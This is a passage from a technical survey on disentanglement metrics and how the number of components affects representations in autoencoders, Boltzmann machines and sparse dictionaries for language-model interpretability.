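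The encoder in the last row lost no information. With two components per factor, it stored a sine and a cosine. With more than two, it divided the factor's range into intervals and used a separate component for each. MCC matches each factor with only one component, so the score falls as more components encode the factor and each resembles it less. Sparse dictionaries may divide up concepts in a similar way, so a lower MCC in a larger dictionary doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is harder to recover.

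The stability in the first row doesn't extend to MIG, which copies bring down to 0.

The overall verdicts of Joshi and colleagues were:

| Score | Correlated factors | Missing or redundant factors | Extra components | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| R² | Passes | Partly | Fails | Passes |
| DCI disentanglement | Partly | Partly | Fails | Partly |
| MIG | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly |

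No score passes when a representation has more components than factors. MCC fails in every case, yet it was the most common choice in the 62 papers on identifiability and causal representations that Joshi and colleagues reviewed. Of those papers, 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI.

The researchers acknowledge that their tests left out discrete factors, such as shape in dSprites, and encoders that add noise, such as those of VAEs. They also acknowledge that they didn't check how often trained encoders resemble the hand-built ones, so the experiments show that these errors can happen but not how common they are.

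### Why noise gets a positive MCC

For the fourth property, Joshi and colleagues filled the components with random numbers. R² stayed near 0 because it measures predictions on new data. DCI disentanglement rose moderately in small samples. MCC reached 0.83 when there were half as many components as samples.

The reason is that MCC searches for the best match. If a component is unrelated to a factor, their true correlation is 0, but the correlation measured on n samples varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The chance that it exceeds some value t in size shrinks roughly like exp(−nt²/2). Among m components, the expected number that exceed t is therefore about

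$$m\,e^{-nt^2/2}.$$

The largest correlation lies near the value of t at which this number is 1. Solving for t gives

$$t\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

MCC matches each factor to a different component. One way to do this is to go through the factors in turn, matching each to the remaining component with which it correlates most strongly. If m is much larger than d, almost m components remain even for the last factor, so every factor gets a correlation near t. The best possible matching has an average correlation at least as high, so t is an approximate lower limit for the average MCC of pure noise. This limit doesn't depend on the number of factors because MCC is an average over them.

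Joshi and colleagues describe the problem as governed by the ratio m/n, and call MCC unreliable when it is above about 0.1. Their formula doesn't depend on that ratio alone, however:

| Components m | Samples n | m/n | √(2 ln m / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 10.2 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The floor depends far more on the number of samples than on the number of components. At a fixed ratio of 0.5, it falls from 0.48 to 0.05 as the sample grows. With 1,000 samples, going from 10 to 500 components raises it only from 0.07 to 0.11.

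The score of 0.83 seems to come from a very small sample. The paper prints values of the formula beside its results, and these fit m = 10 with 100, 50, 20 and 10 samples; 0.83 belongs to the case with 20. Chance correlations can hardly explain such a high score even with 20 samples, because MCC can be no higher than the average of each factor's best correlation, which is only about 0.43 for ten noise components. With four samples, noise would give roughly 0.85, so the researchers may have computed the correlations on a held-out fifth of the data. The qualitative warning still holds, but 0.83 is not the score to expect from a large representation with thousands of samples.

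### MED, a score for a thousand components

Cao, Nai and colleagues encountered these problems with trained models in *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022). They studied networks trained with methods such as BYOL, which learn by giving similar representations to two altered versions of the same image, without comparing it with other images. These networks usually need about 1,000 components, whereas most work on disentanglement had used around ten.

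At that size, the usual scores were no longer meaningful. A network with 1,000 components and random, untrained weights got a FactorVAE score of 61.4 out of 100 on dSprites, close to many trained VAEs with ten components. On SmallNORB, BYOL did well compared with VAEs on BetaVAE, FactorVAE and DCI but badly on MIG and SAP. Cao and colleagues explain that extra components give a classifier more patterns to exploit but make it harder for any one component to score far above the second-best. They add that boosted trees tend to produce importance tables with few large entries, which favours large models under DCI and could also contribute to the rise from 0.42 to 0.80.

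Their replacement is MED, short for mutual information based entropy disentanglement. It keeps the DCI formula but takes the importances from mutual information instead of a predictor:

$$R_{ij}=\frac{I(z_j;y_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{m}I(z_k;y_i)}.$$

Each entry is the information that component j gives about factor i, divided by the sum of this quantity over all components. The remaining steps are the same as in DCI disentanglement. On one BYOL model with 1,000 components, MED took less than 20 seconds, while DCI with boosted trees took more than 14 hours.

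Top-k MED asks whether a large representation contains a small disentangled part. It assigns each component to the factor for which it is most important, keeps the k cleanest components for each factor, and computes MED on those alone. Cao and colleagues used k = 2 or 3. Some of the results, out of 100, were:

| Model and score | dSprites | Shapes3D | Cars3D | SmallNORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, 10 components, MED | 32.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 | 24.4 |
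| BYOL, 1,000 components, MED | 31.3 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| β-VAE, 1,000 components, top-k MED | 16.6 | 19.2 | 29.2 | 15.8 |
| BYOL, 1,000 components, top-k MED | 53.7 | 19.7 | 31.8 | 25.7 |

BYOL's full representation was much less disentangled than the small β-VAE's on three of the four datasets. But it contained a more disentangled subset of components than the β-VAE of the same size, by a wide margin on dSprites and a very small one on Shapes3D. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, every method scored below 8.

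On dSprites, BYOL's MED and top-2 MED rose with the number of components up to around 512, then levelled off, while both scores fell for the VAEs. Cao and colleagues conclude that it may be better to train a large representation and require only part of it to be disentangled. The comparison somewhat favours this approach, because top-k MED uses the factor labels to choose the components, and a larger representation has more to choose from.

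MED itself also has a problem with large representations, because its slight overestimates of mutual information for noise components add up. For example, suppose 995 components of pure noise are added to a perfect five-component representation of dSprites. With 10,000 samples and 20 bins per component, which are common settings, each noise component appears to give about 0.05 bits about orientation. Together they appear to give over 50 bits, while the component that actually stores orientation gives fewer than 5. After the same calculation for the other factors, MED is about 0.2 instead of 1. This could explain some of the VAEs' decline if many of their extra components carried little information but were not exactly constant.

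Cao and colleagues checked MED against decoded images, and models with higher MED scores looked better separated. The check used only VAEs, so it doesn't show how MED behaves at 1,000 components. Like the other scores based on single components, MED misses the shape in code C.

### Comparing representations of different sizes

Every score can drift with m, so a difference in score between a small and a large representation means little without controls. For representations with more components than factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend comparing them with controls that have exactly as many components as factors. Controls of the same size as each representation also help, because they show how far a score drifts with m alone. These are easy to build on data with known factors. For each m, one control can be a linear mixture of the true factors, and another can be a clean code padded with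 copies or noise. If a trained model with 50 components has a DCI disentanglement of 0.8, and a linear mixture with 50 components also has 0.8, the model's score is no evidence of disentanglement.

Another way to match m is to select the same number of components from each representation. The selection should use different samples from those used to compute the final score. Otherwise the larger representation benefits from having more chances to fit noise.

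Every comparison also needs a noise baseline with the same m, n and d, scored with the same predictors and bins. The baseline can be random numbers, but shuffling the representations across inputs is often better because it preserves each component's distribution. If the baseline scores well above 0, the first remedy is to use more samples.

Using several scores helps because their errors differ. A high DCI disentanglement with a low MCC suggests that factors are spread over groups of components. If both scores rise with m but the linear mixture's scores rise just as much, the cause is probably that there are more components to choose from. A high MCC with an R² near 0 on new data is a sign of noise. Carbonneau and colleagues advise reporting modularity, compactness and explicitness separately, and for each factor, since an average can hide a factor that is missing altogether. They also recommend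 repeating the measurement, and the results of Locatello and colleagues strongly support repeating the training with many seeds at every size.

Nobody can build the linear mixture or the clean code for a language model's activations, because the true factors are unknown. For any concept they can label, researchers can still use the noise baseline and compare equal numbers of selected components.

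## Changing the number of components in Boltzmann machines and autoencoders

Few researchers have trained the same kind of model at several sizes and measured how its components interact at each one. Pinchaud (2019) did this with restricted Boltzmann machines in *Unsupervised pre-training helps to conserve views from input distribution*. Most studies of autoencoder size instead count active components or compare scores, and their results look quite different.

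### Independence given the label

A restricted Boltzmann machine, or RBM, has a layer of visible units for the image and a layer of hidden units, which are its components. Connections run only between the layers, so once the image is known, each hidden unit switches on independently of the others, with probability

$$P(z_j=1\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i W_{ji}x_i+c_j\Big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

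Training uses no labels. It sets the weights W and offsets c so that the machine assigns a high probability to the training images. In a stack of RBMs, the hidden units of one machine are the visible units of the next. Researchers used such stacks for pre-training, learning a representation from unlabelled images before training the network to classify images.

Pinchaud considers a single factor, the label y of the later task, and calls it disentangled if the components are independent once the label is known. Components that all predict the same label depend on each other overall, but they can be independent given the label.

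For binary components, Pinchaud proves that this condition lets a linear model extract the label. Bayes' rule shows why. If y is 0 or 1 and the components are independent given y, then

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid z)}{P(y=0\mid z)}=\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\frac{P(z_j\mid y=1)}{P(z_j\mid y=0)}.$$

Each zⱼ is 0 or 1, so each term in the sum has only two possible values and is linear in zⱼ, because a straight line fits any two points. The sum is therefore a weighted sum of the components plus a constant, and the best possible prediction is 1 whenever this sum is positive. The argument would fail for continuous components because the terms could be nonlinear.

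Exact independence is a strong condition. If independent components determine a binary label with certainty, one of them must always be 0 for one class and 1 for the other. The theorem is more useful when each component gives only weak evidence about the label and a classifier has to add up that evidence.

### An information profile for groups of components

To measure how far a representation is from this condition, Pinchaud uses total correlation given the label, divided by the number of components so that groups of different sizes are comparable. For groups S of k components, the measure is

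$$D(k)=\operatorname*{average}_{|S|=k}\ \frac1k\Big(\sum_{j\in S}H(z_j\mid y)-H(z_S\mid y)\Big).$$

The information profile f(k) is the average information that one component adds about the label for someone who already knows k others. Adding up its values gives the average information F(k) in a group of k components:

$$f(k)=\operatorname*{average}_{j,\;|S|=k}\ I(z_j;y\mid z_S),\qquad F(k)=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}f(i).$$

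If f rises above f(0), synergy prevails, and if it falls below f(0), redundancy does. The interaction measure sums these changes:

$$C(k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f(i)-f(0)\big)=F(k+1)-(k+1)f(0).$$

Each difference f(i) − f(0) is the interaction information J from earlier, averaged over components and groups of other components. The second form of C(k) compares the information in a group with the sum of the information its members give separately. Synergy and redundancy can therefore cancel out in C, as they can in J.

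The two-bit example gives these values in bits, where C and D cover all the components:

| Code and label | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A, shape | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Code B, colour | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Code C, shape | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.5 |

Code B contains two copies of colour but still satisfies independence given the label, because both copies are constant once the colour is known. Independence given the label makes the first term of J = I(a;b | y) − I(a;b) zero, so it rules out net synergy (J > 0) but allows any amount of redundancy.

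Pinchaud wants some repetition among the components. A view is any group of components, and a complete view contains all the information about the label. For example, either half of a face may be enough to recognise someone. A classifier could combine predictions from several views, which should make it more stable when training data are scarce. Pinchaud estimates that m/k separate views each contain F(k) bits.

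### Larger Boltzmann machines on handwritten digits

The experiments used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. The label was whether the digit was odd or even, or about 1 bit of information. Testing every group of components is impossible, so Pinchaud sampled 100 groups for each component and group size, and estimated the entropies from 32 samples per group. The estimates were accurate on artificial components that were independent given the label, but Pinchaud expected them to be noisier for other distributions.

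In the raw pixels, f(k) peaked at about 40 known pixels, far above f(0), so the pixels have strong synergy about parity. Stacks of RBMs with 784 components per layer reduced this synergy, and f(k) became flatter with each layer. Conditional total correlation also fell with depth, but so did the number of views. A supervised RBM seemed to learn only one view, just enough for its task. Pinchaud had designed another supervised model to learn many views, and it did, but the views were highly redundant.

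Pinchaud then trained stacked RBMs of different sizes. The larger representations kept more views, and their components interacted little and had low conditional total correlation. The smaller ones had high conditional total correlation and either kept the synergy of the pixels or learned redundant components. Low conditional total correlation already limits synergy, so these results support each other less than they seem to.

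Averaging over random groups could in principle make any large representation look good. Suppose 784 components form 392 pairs, each of which hides the label as code C does. A second component adds only 1/783 bits on average, because it rarely belongs to the same pair as the first. If there were only one pair, it would add a full bit. Pinchaud reduces this problem by plotting the quantity C against the information F instead of against k. In this example f(0) = 0, so C equals the information in the group at every size, and the synergy stays visible.

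The components of a large representation can be non-interacting only within smaller groups, because the label has only 1 bit. If 784 components each gave 0.01 bits about it, they would add up to 7.84 bits, and C over all of them could be at most −6.84. A larger number of complete views also means that more groups repeat the same bit. The larger RBMs therefore had less synergy within groups, but probably more redundancy between them.

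This is a single workshop paper by one author, and it uses one dataset, one binary label and binary components. It shows that more components can reduce synergy, but it cannot show how general the effect is.

### How a penalty switches off spare components

The usual training of an RBM doesn't charge for each component it uses, but a VAE's does. A simple calculation shows how this charge makes the size used differ from the size allotted. Suppose that the data vary along independent Gaussian directions, and that one component spends R nats of information on a direction with variance v. The best reconstruction leaves an error of v e^(−2R), so the model minimises

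$$v\,e^{-2R}+\beta R .$$

The first small amount of information reduces the error at a rate of 2v and costs β. If v is below β/2, it isn't worth paying for, and the component stays switched off. Otherwise, the best amount is

$$R=\tfrac12\ln\frac{2v}{\beta}.$$

For example, data might have four directions with variances of 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.04. Three components are active when β = 0.2, which sets the threshold at 0.1, and two are active when β = 1, which raises it to 0.5. A model with 128 components has the same number active as one with 8, because there are only four directions to encode. The number of active components depends on both the data and β, and is not simply the number of factors.

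The penalty also discourages copies. Suppose two components hold noisy copies of the same direction, each with a signal variance nine times its noise variance. Each adds ½ ln 10 ≈ 1.15 nats to the penalty, for a total of 2.30, but together they provide only ½ ln 19 ≈ 1.47 nats of information. A single, more precise component could provide the same information with a penalty of 1.47 nats.

### Models that left components unused

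The clearest example of this in real data is in *Machines Learn to Infer Stellar Parameters*, where Sedaghat, Romaniello and colleagues (2020) trained a β-VAE on about 270,000 spectra, mostly of stars, each with 327,680 values. They counted a component as informative if its values differed enough between objects. With a penalty weight of 0.3, a network with 8 components and one with 128 both had exactly six informative components.

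With a lower weight, more components varied, but some were strongly correlated. With a higher weight, fewer varied, and they captured only the overall shape of the spectrum. Sedaghat and colleagues chose 0.3 as a compromise between separation and detail, so the agreement on six holds at that setting and does not give the number of physical factors.

The number of informative components also depended on how the spectra were weighted. One star accounted for about 20,000 of them. The main experiment gave frequently observed objects less weight, and without this correction the network had five informative components instead of six. Two components were the same in both cases, one for a star's temperature and one for its speed towards or away from Earth.

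The temperature component also tracked surface gravity, because temperature and gravity were correlated in the sample. Sedaghat and colleagues suspect that the rest of the information about gravity was in one of the components they had discarded. A component classed as uninformative may therefore still contain some information, but too little to pass the threshold.

In *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 2,000 data points from three known, independent factors and gave each model six components. β-TCVAE recovered the factors well, as did their own model, PDisVAE, which penalises dependence between groups of components but allows it within a group. In this experiment, PDisVAE's components were divided into three groups of two.

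Li and colleagues found PDisVAE's spare capacity by looking within each group for a direction that contained only Gaussian noise. The spare capacity did not appear as three constant components. Both components of a pair can vary with the input even if the pair contains only one factor, so counting active components may overstate the number of dimensions in use.

Another VAE replaced the standard Gaussian reference with a non-Gaussian distribution, which encourages the components to become independent. On the same data, it found six poorly separated components instead of three factors and three noise components. Li and colleagues think its reference distribution was too rigid to allow spare components.

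The number of components can also matter within a single factor. On face photographs, with the total fixed at 12 components, PDisVAE used one component for background colour when each component formed its own group, and two or three when the groups were larger. The larger groups could represent a wider range of colours. On recordings from a mouse's brain, the reconstruction error was 0.049 with six groups of two components and 0.059 with six single components.

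### Penalties without noise

Models other than VAEs can also switch off components. Schwarz, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders*, compared a β-VAE with two autoencoders that add no noise to their components. One penalises squared correlations between components, and the other penalises departures from orthogonality. The data were simulations of a periodic flow past two plates. Two components can describe this flow accurately, and the researchers trained the models with two components and then with ten.

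With ten components, two were clearly active when the correlation penalty had a weight of 1 or 0.1, and four were when the weight was 0.01. For the weight of 0.1, Schwarz and colleagues changed one component at a time and decoded the result. Changing one active component moved the flow pattern vertically, and changing the other moved it horizontally. The two inactive components they tested had almost no effect.

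It isn't obvious from the formula why training left eight components inactive, because the correlation penalty allows extra active components if they are uncorrelated. If θ is the phase of a periodic flow, then cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on are all uncorrelated over a full cycle. The penalty would be zero for ten such components, although two would be enough. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushes components towards their average values.

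The orthogonality penalty works against switching components off. If Z is the table of component values for a batch of inputs, it adds a cost proportional to

$$\|Z^{\mathsf T}Z-I\|^2 .$$

The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal, so each component's squared values should add up to 1, and a component that is always 0 is penalized. In the experiment, the components had similar spreads, and no two clearly stood out. At one setting, two of the most active components both moved the flow horizontally.

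The β-VAE's results also depended on its penalty weight. At 0.0001, two components clearly controlled the flow. At 0.00001, three were most active and many others carried some information. At 0.001, the penalty was near zero for all ten components, which suggests that the model had stopped using them. However, a model with two components had trained successfully at the same weight. The simple calculation above doesn't predict this difference because it gives the best solution but doesn't show whether training will find it.

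The β-VAE also shows why "active" needs a careful definition. A switched-off component in a VAE still varies because the encoder adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the spread of its noisy values can make it look active. The KL penalty is a better but imperfect guide. At β = 0.0001, one component had the second-highest KL penalty of the ten, but changing it hardly affected the decoded flow.

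### A model that used every component

In *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing*, Jimenez-Navarro, Guerrero-Viu and Masia (2025) found that one representation size worked best, rather than that the number of active components stayed stable. They trained a variant of FactorVAE on 98,550 images of 30 objects in 365 materials under 9 lighting conditions. The decoder received the object's shape separately, so the components only had to represent its material and lighting.

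Representations with three to ten components were compared using two scores based on mutual information, one for interpretability and one for disentanglement. Six components gave the best balance. Smaller representations tended to mix properties, while larger ones tended to spread the same information over more components, which made them harder to interpret. The six components represented lightness, gloss, two directions of lighting and two directions of hue. Hue is cyclic, so using two components for it is consistent with the argument for storing an angle as a sine and a cosine.

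Part of the spreading probably comes from the training objective. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues wanted to prevent components from switching off, so they replaced the usual sum of the KL penalties with a norm of order 3:

$$\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m}KL_j^{\,3}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

Suppose a model needs 6 nats of information in total. The usual sum is 6 whether three components carry 2 nats each or six carry 1 nat each. The new penalty is 2.88 for three components and 1.82 for six. Even the two noisy copies from the earlier example now have a slightly lower penalty (1.45) than a single component with the same information (1.47).

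This change helped at six components, where going back to the usual sum lowered the interpretability score from 0.29 to 0.25. At larger sizes, however, the same penalty rewards the model for using unnecessary components. The decline above six components may therefore reflect this penalty more than a general property of autoencoders.

### Penalising capacity and interaction together

In the stellar model, one component changed the spectrum only if the temperature component indicated a star cooler than about 4,500 K. Two components can therefore be nearly uncorrelated and still interact when the decoder turns them into an output. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2025) built a theory of disentanglement on this second kind of interaction, which they define using derivatives of the decoder rather than information.

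They divide the components into groups called slots, one for each concept, such as an object in a scene. If two components affect different pixels, they don't interact. If they affect the same pixel but their effects simply add up, as in x = z₁ + z₂, they have a first-order interaction. In x = z₁z₂, each component changes the effect of the other, so the interaction is second-order. In general, components have at most nth-order interactions (here n is the order, not the number of samples) if all their mixed derivatives of order n + 1 and above are zero.

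Codes A and C illustrate the difference if we write their bits as −1 and 1. A decoder can read the shape from one component of code A, but has to multiply two components of code C. The theory itself assumes continuous factors.

Its main assumption is that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, a car can move along a street without changing the buildings, but its front half cannot move without its back half. More precisely, different concepts have at most nth-order interactions, and no concept can be split into two parts that also have at most nth-order interactions. Brady and colleagues prove that a model then recovers the concepts if it meets two requirements:

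- It can reconstruct the data without using more components than necessary.
- Its own slots have at most nth-order interactions.

The proof covers n = 0, 1 and 2, and needs technical conditions on the decoder and on which combinations of factors occur. Its main idea is that a model splitting one concept between two slots would have to reproduce the more complex interaction between them, which the second requirement forbids.

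The first requirement is needed because the second applies only to the decoder. Suppose the slot for a cube has spare components, and the encoder stores a copy of a nearby cylinder there. If the decoder ignores the copy, the reconstruction is perfect and the slots don't interact, but the cube's slot still contains information about the cylinder. Limiting capacity can remove the copy. Since the right number of components is usually unknown, Brady and colleagues allot more than necessary and use the VAE's KL penalty to discourage the encoder from using the extra ones.

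For the second requirement, computing high-order derivatives would take too long. They instead use a transformer decoder, in which each pixel gives every slot an attention weight that determines how much the slot contributes to it. If A_{pk} is the weight that pixel p gives to slot k, the penalty adds up the products A_{pj}A_{pk} for all pairs of different slots. It is zero only if every pixel uses a single slot. The whole objective is

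$$L=L_{\text{reconstruction}}+\alpha L_{\text{interaction}}+\beta L_{KL}.$$

They tested it on two sets of images with several objects. In Sprites, the objects barely interact, while in CLEVR6 they cast shadows and reflect each other. The first score below measures whether the pixels of each object depend mainly on one slot. The second measures how far each pixel depends on one slot alone. Both are averages of three runs, and 100 is the maximum:

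| Penalties used | Sprites, object score | Sprites, single-slot score | CLEVR6, object score | CLEVR6, single-slot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Interaction only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Capacity only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Both | 93.7 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

The capacity penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the interaction penalty raised the single-slot score by 2 to 4 points and hardly changed the object score. The interaction penalty alone helped on Sprites but not on CLEVR6, where the object score also varied widely between runs.

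Some interaction between slots should remain, because a decoder that draws each slot separately could not reproduce the reflections in CLEVR6, despite a single-slot score of 95.3. These experiments used objects as concepts and did not vary the number of components, so they support penalising capacity but do not show how the benefit depends on that number.

### Why the results differ

These studies give at least three answers to what happens when a representation gets larger. Pinchaud found less synergy, Sedaghat and colleagues found the same number of informative components, and Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues found that information spread out beyond six. The models differ in what training does with a spare component:

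| Study | Components | Effect of training on spare components | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinchaud | Several sizes | No charge for using them | Less synergy and more views in larger models |
| Sedaghat and colleagues | 8 and 128 | KL penalty favours switching them off | Six informative at both sizes |
| Li and colleagues | 6 for three factors | KL and dependence penalties | Three factors recovered, the rest noise |
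| Schwarz and colleagues | 10 where two suffice | Correlation penalty | Two or four active, depending on the weight |
| Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues | 3 to 10 | Modified KL penalty rewards spreading | Best balance at six |

The same number of components can also hold less information in an RBM than in a VAE. A binary component carries at most 1 bit, so a small RBM soon runs out of capacity and may have to encode the label in combinations of components. A continuous component in a VAE can carry several bits, which is why eight components were enough for the VAE to have six informative ones.

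The studies also measured different things. Pinchaud measured interaction with respect to only one label, so the results don't cover other properties of the digits. The autoencoder studies mostly looked at the whole input, and none measured redundancy and synergy about known factors at each size. Tokui and Sato measured both in VAEs, but always with six components. Another complication is that the usual estimate of total correlation in β-TCVAE can itself reward switching components off.

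The same penalty weight may have a different effect at different representation sizes. Schwarz and colleagues divide their correlation penalty by m², where m is the number of components, so going from two components to ten reduces the penalty on each correlated pair to a twenty-fifth of its value. They also point out that an earlier study of the same flow divided the KL penalty by m, which would reduce the penalty on each component to a fifth. An experiment that keeps such a weight constant while adding components therefore also weakens the penalty on each component or pair.

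## Larger sparse dictionaries: split, new and duplicate features

The factors behind a language model's activations are unknown, and so is their number. Researchers therefore mostly compare sparse dictionaries of different sizes with each other, instead of checking components against factors. They call a component together with its direction a feature.

Extra components also serve a different purpose in a sparse dictionary. If activation vectors have 768 entries, 768 independent directions are enough to build any vector exactly, provided that strengths can be negative, but this usually takes almost all the directions at once. With more directions available, the autoencoder can build each vector from fewer of them. A new feature can therefore improve a sparse autoencoder's objective in two ways. It can reduce the reconstruction error by supplying information the smaller dictionary had lost,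 or it can reduce the penalty on active components by rearranging information that was already there.

### Why features split

Feature splitting is mainly a rearrangement of the second kind. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) describes a well-known example from 2023 involving base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, while larger ones had separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64.

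Representing a combination of two features with a single feature can lower the penalty. Suppose that "base64" and "letter" correspond to perpendicular directions of length 1, and that a token's activation vector is their sum. Two general features reconstruct the vector with a strength of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. A single feature for "letter in base64", pointing along the sum, needs a strength of only √2 ≈ 1.41, so it gives the same reconstruction with a 29% lower penalty. Only a large dictionary has room for a separate feature for every such combination.

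Dorrell proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another feature is. A "labrador" feature next to a "dog" feature would break this rule, because every labrador is a dog. Training can avoid the conflict by replacing "dog" with separate features for different breeds, or through absorption, in which the general feature does not activate on the cases a specific feature covers. The disappearance of a general feature is therefore no evidence that the language model lacks the general concept.

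The proof concerns ideal dictionaries, but trained ones seem to follow the rule too. Dorrell tested the pairwise version of the condition on a dictionary for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and found no violations among 3,700 features (about 14 million ordered pairs). Violations appeared when the same dictionary processed code or French and German Wikipedia, which differ from its training text.

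In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the dictionary with about 1 million components has a broad feature for monuments and popular tourist attractions, and the one with 34 million has a narrower feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. This pair alone doesn't establish that the first feature split to produce the second. Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts generally require a larger dictionary to have a feature. Some of the narrow features in a large dictionary may therefore be new, representing concepts too rare to have features in a smaller one.

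### Inserting new features into a small dictionary

To separate new features from split ones, Bussmann and Leask trained eight dictionaries on the same activations from the middle of GPT-2 small, where each vector has 768 entries. Five of them are shown here:

| Features | Mean squared error | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 35.2 |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 39.5 |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 43.8 |
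| 24,576 | 1.33 | 42.9 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 43.9 |

A 128-fold increase in dictionary size cut the error by 58%, with diminishing returns. The number of active features per token hardly changed after the first few doublings.

For each feature in the 1,536-feature dictionary, the researchers found the most similar feature in the 768-feature dictionary, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature for the word "with" had a near-exact counterpart, at 0.99. A feature for "make sure" had no close counterpart. Its best match, at 0.35, responded to words such as "suggest" and "note". When "make sure" was present, the smaller dictionary's error in reconstructing activations was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was only 0.29 higher.

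The next step was stitching. Bussmann and Leask inserted each of the 1,536 features into the small dictionary, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error:

| Highest similarity to an existing feature | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Most of the dissimilar features improved the reconstruction, so they added information that the small dictionary was missing. Most of the similar ones made it worse because they added a direction that the small dictionary already reconstructed. If a token's activation contains one unit of the "with" direction and two features each add one unit, the reconstruction has one unit too many.

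Overall, Bussmann and Leask describe about 65% of a larger dictionary's features as similar to existing ones and about 35% as new. In the comparison above, 57% are similar and 43% are new. Inserting all 657 dissimilar features together reduced the small dictionary's error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% difference between the two original dictionaries.

Similar features can still be useful as replacements. Replacing a feature in the small dictionary with the similar features from the larger one usually raised the error but almost always reduced the number of active features, as expected if splitting mainly lowers the penalty.

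They also built dictionaries by starting with one of 768 features, adding only the features from successively larger dictionaries that were unlike those already included, and then retraining the directions. One such stitched dictionary, with 40,214 features, had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. The comparison is unfair because stitched dictionaries have many more features active per token. One with 10,485 features had about 110 active, while an ordinary one with 12,288 had about 44. Weakening the sparsity penalty would also lower the error and increase the number of active features.

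The percentages depend on the threshold of 0.7, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. In the base64 example, the "letter in base64" direction has a similarity of 0.71 to each of its two parts, so it would narrowly count as similar. A feature that combined three perpendicular directions equally would have a similarity of only 0.58 to each and would count as new, even if the small dictionary contained all three. The error test suggests that most of the 657 features were not combinations like this. The researchers got similar results on a second language model, Pythia-410M, but did not test much larger models or other parts of the network.

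### Features that are not basic units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique (every training run finds it), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature can be divided further). In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) summarise the result as evidence against all three properties.

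The stitching results are evidence against completeness, since larger dictionaries keep adding features that smaller ones lack. To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues used meta-SAEs. A meta-SAE is a second sparse autoencoder trained to reconstruct each direction in the first dictionary from a few shared parts. If the reconstruction succeeds, the original features were not atomic. For example, the direction for "letter in base64" could be the sum of a base64 part and a letter part, and the letter part could recur in features for other kinds of text.

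A larger dictionary can therefore have narrower features that are no simpler. A component for "letter in base64" is modular if that combination counts as one factor, but not if base64 and letters are separate factors, because it then carries information about both. Without a list of factors, a researcher's choice of dictionary size partly determines what counts as a factor.

### One direction for every data point

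As dictionaries grow, features might keep splitting until every input has its own. Dorrell shows that the objective favors this outcome when the dictionary is wide enough. Dorrell keeps the sparse autoencoder's objective, but writes the penalty weight as 2λ and gives every direction length 1, which only rescales the solutions. Dorrell also lets the strengths be any nonnegative numbers, instead of requiring an encoder to compute them.

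The argument extends the base64 calculation. Suppose that reaching a data point from the offset b takes 3 units along one direction and 4 along a perpendicular one, for a total strength of 7. A new direction pointing straight from b to the data point needs a strength of only 5. A straight line is never longer than a detour, so a new direction can reduce the total strength in this way wherever a data point uses two different directions. With enough directions, one optimal dictionary has a direction for each data point and exactly one active feature per input, which makes it a lookup table of its training data.

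Fewer directions are enough in two cases. Data points on the same ray from b can share a direction, because they differ only in strength. Points close to b need no direction at all. If a point is at distance r from b and has its own direction, its share of the objective is (r − z)² + 2λz. The best strength is

$$z=\max(0,\;r-\lambda),$$

so a point closer than λ isn't worth encoding, and any other point keeps an error of length λ. This fits Dorrell's general stopping rule, which is that another feature cannot help once no data point's error is longer than λ. In one test, the data formed a cross in two dimensions and the dictionary had room for 30 features. Only four became active, one for each arm.

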